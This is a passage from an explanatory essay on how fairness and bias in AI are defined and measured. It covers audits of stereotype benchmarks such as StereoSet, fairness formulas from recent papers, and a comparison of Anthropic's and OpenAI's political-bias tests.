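The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system wasn't working properly, according to the municipality's official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The notice does not mention Smart Check. A year later the city set up a replacement under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). Like the old one, the new body can only advise, though the city's executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time. Former members of the Participation Council can't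 join, which the city says is meant to give other people a turn.

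## Bias tests for language models: writing the definition down

Amsterdam announced which measure of fairness it had chosen, so its critics knew what they were disputing. The researchers who built the first popular bias tests for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, were mostly less explicit. They collected thousands of test sentences about stereotypes without explaining in any detail what they counted as a stereotype.

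### The Norwegian salmon test

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to a stereotype and an alternative. In a collection called StereoSet, the model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the stereotype the higher probability, and an ideal model would score 50 per cent. CrowS-Pairs works in much the same way. Two other collections, WinoBias and Winogender, consist of sentences in which a program has to work out whom "he" or "she" refers to. Researchers use them to test whether the program makes more mistakes when a woman does a job that mostly men do.

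In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) audited all four collections. Four of the researchers separately read tests from each collection and listed what seemed wrong with them. They then used the combined list to label a random sample of 100 tests from each collection, or all 120 for Winogender. The table shows their estimates of how many tests had no faults and how many had nothing worse than basic errors such as misspellings.

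| Collection | Pairs | No faults | Basic slips at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, one sentence | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, two sentences | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, needs only grammar | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

StereoSet labels one of its tests as being about race. The test begins "I really like Norweigan salmon" (the misspelling is in the original). The model must then choose between an exchange student who became the star of the art shows and plays, which counts as the stereotype, and one who was the star of the football team. Norwegian is a nationality, not a race, the opening sentence is about fish rather than people, and it is hard to say which student a good model should prefer.

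Proofreading would not have fixed most of the faults. One CrowS-Pairs test compares a Scottish racehorse with an American one. A StereoSet test contrasts a caring mother with a mean one, but the more harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, and a test for that has to mention fathers. The target of 50 per cent is also odd, because a model could meet it by rating insults as likely as compliments, even though some stereotypes are so demeaning that it should hardly ever produce them.

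Blodgett and colleagues looked for any clear definition of stereotyping in the tests, rather than imposing their own, and accepted that researchers could reasonably choose different ones. This makes the audit more persuasive, because people can reject the salmon test without sharing a theory of stereotyping, just as the director and the councillor could both reject a leaked exam. But the audit still relied on some theory. They faulted a pair about being scammed by an Italian or a Californian estate agent because it involved no inequality of social power. Someone who thinks any group can be stereotyped would restore that pair, and some of the percentages would rise.

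Developers have partly moved on from older collections such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, though Wallach and colleagues still described these two as widely used in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the safety and abilities of its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) to measure demographic bias. Many of BBQ's questions leave out the fact needed to answer them. One might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them forgot an appointment. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that picks the old man has made a mistake on almost any view of stereotyping. This makes it clear what a good model should do, but only for multiple-choice questions. Researchers have proposed at least 15 other measures to judge what models write freely.

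### From a vague idea to a score

Wallach and colleagues think the builders of these tests went from a vague concept to an instrument without the explicit definition that Adcock and Collier put between the two. The online workers who wrote the sentences therefore had to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype. They might have disagreed, for example, about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

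To show how it could be done better, Wallach and colleagues work through the example of measuring how much a chatbot demeans social groups:

1. Choose the groups, for instance women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.
2. Choose a definition. Theirs covers text "with dehumanizing or offensive associations" and text that otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity.
3. List patterns that a reader could recognise. Research on language suggests five: equating a group with an animal, calling for its members to be treated like animals, equating it with an object, giving it the qualities of an object, and equating it with a disease.
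4. Say how the patterns make up a score. Here the score for a piece of text is the number of times any of them occurs.
5. Decide who will count the patterns, write them a guide with examples and counterexamples, and try it out.
6. Collect a sample of the chatbot's replies, count the patterns and add up the scores.

Suppose the chatbot writes three replies. The first compares older workers to rusty machines twice and to a disease once, so it scores 3. The second says that people with a certain disability belong in cages, so it scores 1. The third contains a slur and scores 0.

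People can see problems with this list without understanding software. Wallach and colleagues themselves imagine a colleague pointing out that it leaves out slurs. A disabled reader might add that people often call disabled people "inspirational" for doing ordinary things, which matches none of the five patterns. The second reply exposes another problem. By adding up the patterns, the designers have made a value judgment that a call to put people in cages is a third as bad as three rude comparisons.

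All these objections concern the first four steps. If a programming error in the last two steps left one pattern out of the total, finding it would probably take a technical audit. But people can still object to how a company uses the result. A company that blocks every reply with a high score may also block replies to disabled people who want help writing about insults they have received.

This procedure gives people a definition to argue about, but no way to settle their disagreements. Some disabled people may like being called inspirational, and the designers would then have to choose whose view to follow, and could only record what they chose and why. Wallach and colleagues ask for no more than this, so their proposal supports the weak version of the argument, which is that people have to state a theory but need not share it.

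### Whether the extra work is worth it

Wallach and colleagues reply to six objections they have heard in conversation, several of which are about effort. Some people say they already think about their assumptions. Wallach and colleagues answer that writing the assumptions down should then be easy, and may reveal some that were missed. They say people without the time or money to work with social scientists can still use the method, though this is unwise when much depends on the result. They agree that it will be hard to get a whole field to change its habits.

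Other critics say that they already check their instruments against labelled data, or that testing AI isn't social science. Wallach and colleagues answer that agreement with a set of labels is one narrow kind of validity, and that somebody had to produce the labels. They also think AI systems are now so involved in people's lives that measuring their effects is a new kind of social science.

The remaining objection is that current tests are flawed but "kind of work". Wallach and colleagues reply that this is no longer good enough for systems in such wide use, and that people need to know when two results are comparable. The objection is stronger for some constructs than for others. Researchers disagree about what mathematical reasoning is, but a wrong answer to an equation is wrong under every definition. A test of reasoning can therefore be useful before anyone has defined reasoning properly,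 much as Regnault could compare thermometers before anyone understood heat. StereoSet has no equivalent of a correct answer, so if its builders can't say what a stereotype is, there is little reason to think their test works even roughly.

### A form with three blanks

Wallach and colleagues tell people to write a definition but not what a definition of fairness should contain. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, suggest that it should always have the same three parts: the harm or benefit that people receive, the *morally decisive* factors, which may justify a difference in how much of it they get, and the *morally arbitrary* factors, which may not. Their principle, *fair equality of chances*, comes from political philosophy. A system satisfies it if

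F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here b is the benefit or harm, d is the decisive factor, and s and s′ are any two values of the arbitrary factor. F is the distribution of b, meaning how likely people are to get each amount of it. In words, people who are alike in the ways that matter should have the same prospects, whatever their group.

The example of the electricians' college shows how much depends on d. The benefit is a place on the course, and the arbitrary factor is which half of the city someone lives in.

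| What may justify a difference | Chance of a place, north | Chance of a place, south | Satisfies the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 30% | No |
| Whether the applicant would finish | 80% if they would, 30% if not | 60% if they would, 10% if not | No |
| The applicant's test score | Depends only on the score | Depends only on the score | Yes |

The first row defines fairness as equal selection rates and the second as equal error rates. Any college with a single pass mark automatically satisfies the formula in the third. The college is the same in every row, so whether it counts as fair depends entirely on which definition someone writes in the first column.

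Truong and colleagues use the three parts to analyse existing tests, including Counterfactual Sentiment Bias. In this test, a researcher asks a model to complete a sentence such as "My friend is a baker and we", repeats this 50 times, and does the same for an accountant. A second program rates how positive each completion is from 0 to 1. The result is the distance between the two sets of ratings. In one pair of completions, the one where the friends had a grand time organising something scored 0.97 and the one where the speaker kept hearing about a friend's problems scored 0.17, a distance of 0.8.

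The benefit here is a positive description, and the arbitrary factors are gender, country of origin and occupation. No decisive factors are listed, so any difference counts as bias. This is reasonable for countries but doubtful for jobs. Suppose a model's sentences score an average of 0.7 for positivity when they describe accountants and 0.5 when they describe bakers, because bakers in its stories are often tired. If early starts are accepted as a reason for a less positive description, the researcher should compare bakers with accountants who also start work at three in the morning. If those accountants average 0.52, early starts explain most of the apparent bias against bakers.

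Truong and colleagues find other gaps. The test covers ten countries, with no explanation of why those ten were chosen. The rating program may be biased, and it can miss patronising praise because it sounds positive. Nobody has said how large a distance would be unacceptable. They also cite research by Wang and colleagues in which capable models were good at recognising when a characteristic was irrelevant but often failed to recognise when it justified a difference. A test that leaves the space for decisive factors empty can't detect that failure, and may even give a model a better score for it.

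### Whether the form is neutral

Truong and colleagues call their account "ecumenical". They leave it to others to fill in the three parts, and say in a footnote that they take no position on whether anyone morally deserves anything. Many theories fit the account. The college's table accommodates three rival views, and arguing about which row to use is clearer than arguing about whether the college is "fair".

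But using the formula means accepting the view that unfairness is a difference between comparable people. Like Amsterdam's measure, it therefore can't account for the Participation Council's complaint about the number of investigations. A chatbot that insulted everyone equally would satisfy the formula, and levelling down, as in Meta's system, can satisfy it too.

Truong and colleagues partly allow for this. They want designers to set a limit on acceptable harm, and suggest that an error rate of 1 per cent might be tolerable in a general chatbot but not in one that supports people with mental illness. They also say their approach isn't meant for uses that are wrong in themselves. These additions are sensible, but they aren't part of the formula, so designers have to supply them. Someone who thinks fairness is mainly about not harming people without good reason, or about who had the right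 to decide, would not start from this formula.

They make more specific commitments too. They advise designers to pay particular attention to historically marginalised groups, which someone who wants every group to count equally might reject. They also say that no factor can be both decisive and arbitrary, but describe a case where it is hard to tell which a factor is. Giving paying subscribers better answers seems fair, but poorer people are less likely to subscribe. A designer can try to weaken the link between income and subscribing or decide how much of it to tolerate, and people with different theories of justice will tolerate different amounts.

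The form is therefore a partial theory of fairness. It is neutral only among people who already think fairness means treating like cases alike. This group includes the supporters of most of the formulas that testing researchers and computer scientists have proposed, so the form is still useful for them to share.

Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, commit themselves to less. They define bias as the distance between the associations in a text and a reference that the user has to state:

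bias = the sum, over all groups, of |observed share − reference share|

This measure is twice the variance that Meta and the US government agreed on. Suppose a model writes about 100 nurses and makes 90 of them women. If the reference is an equal split, the bias is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the reference is a workforce in which 88 per cent of nurses are women, the bias is only 0.04. If the reference is training data in which 80 per cent of nurses were women, the bias is 0.2, and the model has exaggerated the imbalance in that data. People with different values can use the same formula, as Bommasani and Liang intend. The formula is neutral because it assumes almost nothing about which reference is fair, so it can't help anyone choose between 0.8 and 0.04.

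### Two tests of political bias

AI companies have started to publish definitions of this kind for political bias. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a test with its own definition in October 2025, and Anthropic did the same in November. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration was then intensifying a campaign against "woke AI", so both companies had a reason to look neutral.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) mainly tests for *even-handedness*. The company gives a model two requests on the same subject from opposing sides, such as defending Republican health policy and defending Democratic health policy. It then checks whether both answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

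OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults a single answer can have: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that, and refusing to answer for no good reason. OpenAI wrote five questions on each topic, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative.

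| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics | About 500 questions on 100 topics |
| Who marks the answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |
| Scale | 0 to 100%, higher is better | 0 to 1, lower is better |
| Results | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% | o3 up to 0.138, GPT-4o up to 0.107, GPT-5 models about 30% lower than earlier ones |

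The two definitions can give opposite results. Suppose a chatbot responds to angry questions from the left and the right by agreeing angrily with each user. Both users got equally full answers, so the chatbot could do well on even-handedness, but OpenAI would mark both answers down for amplifying the user's view. If the chatbot is instead calm and balanced with both users but gives one a much longer answer, Anthropic would mark the pair down, while OpenAI might find nothing wrong with either answer by itself. Anthropic also records how often a model mentions opposing views (46 per cent of the time for Opus 4.1 and 35 per cent for Sonnet 4.5), but keeps this separate from the main score.

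In Truong and colleagues' terms, both companies treat the user's politics as arbitrary, but they differ over what may justify unequal treatment. OpenAI requires balanced coverage only where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints, so someone has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Anthropic says Claude should be accurate and present several perspectives where there is no consensus, but its even-handedness score rewards similar strength of evidence on both sides. An accurate model could therefore score lower on a question where the evidence is lopsided.

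Anthropic chose its criteria partly so that models could pass. It explains that the more things it checked, the fewer models would count as even-handed, and that it looked for a compromise. The targets in the Meta settlement were probably chosen in a similar way. Anthropic also concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", but it measured bias using its own definition.

### What an outsider can check

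Anthropic published its requests and its instructions to the grader, the model that marks the answers. Anyone can read them, see that they are almost entirely about American politics, and rerun the test. OpenAI published its five definitions, some sample questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions. An outsider could use these to build a similar test but not to repeat the original.

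The public details make it easier to judge the ranking. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual standing instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini with none. Anthropic warns that such instructions can noticeably change the results, so their absence may have lowered GPT-5's score, though Gemini came first without them. The small gaps at the top also mean little. Gemini led Opus 4.1 by only two points, and when GPT-5 marked a sample of the same answers, its marks agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's about 92 per cent of the time.

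The graders disagreed partly about what the definition meant. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Both graders used the same written instructions, and the difference mattered most for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. People agreed with one another less often than the models did, at 85 per cent in a similar exercise. The models' greater consistency is evidence that the scores are reliable, but two graders can also agree because they make the same mistake.

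Readers also have to check the denominator of a reported bias rate. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 per cent of American conversations on Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same were true of ChatGPT's responses, 0.01 per cent of the total would be about one in 575 of the political ones. That rate is still low, but it is much higher than one in 10,000.

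Anthropic was still using its test in September 2026, when it applied the same 1,350 pairs to Mythos 5.1 in that month's system card, alongside BBQ and a set of election-integrity tests. The following month the company reported scores of 99 per cent for three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that figure.

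It then ran 36 pairs of its own on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, using a grader from another company, and each model passed between 34 and 36 of them. The results are mildly reassuring, but a model that handled 95 per cent of such pairs evenly would still pass all 36 about one time in six. The test is too small to show whether the new scores differ from those of 2025.

The rise to 99 per cent has at least two possible explanations. The models may have become more even-handed, since Anthropic trains them to be. Or the test's questions may have got into the models' training data, because the test has been public since 2025. Truong and colleagues warn that a test stops being a valid guide to real behaviour when this happens. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, but they could write new pairs on new topics and see whether the score stays as high.

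A model with a high score can also have a consistent slant. On 1,350 pairs, a score of 95 per cent means the model handled about 68 unevenly, and 99 per cent means about 14. The score would be the same whether those pairs favoured one party every time or each party half the time. OpenAI found that angry liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. To find the direction of any slant in Claude, anyone can rerun Anthropic's published test and record which side got the worse answer in each uneven pair.
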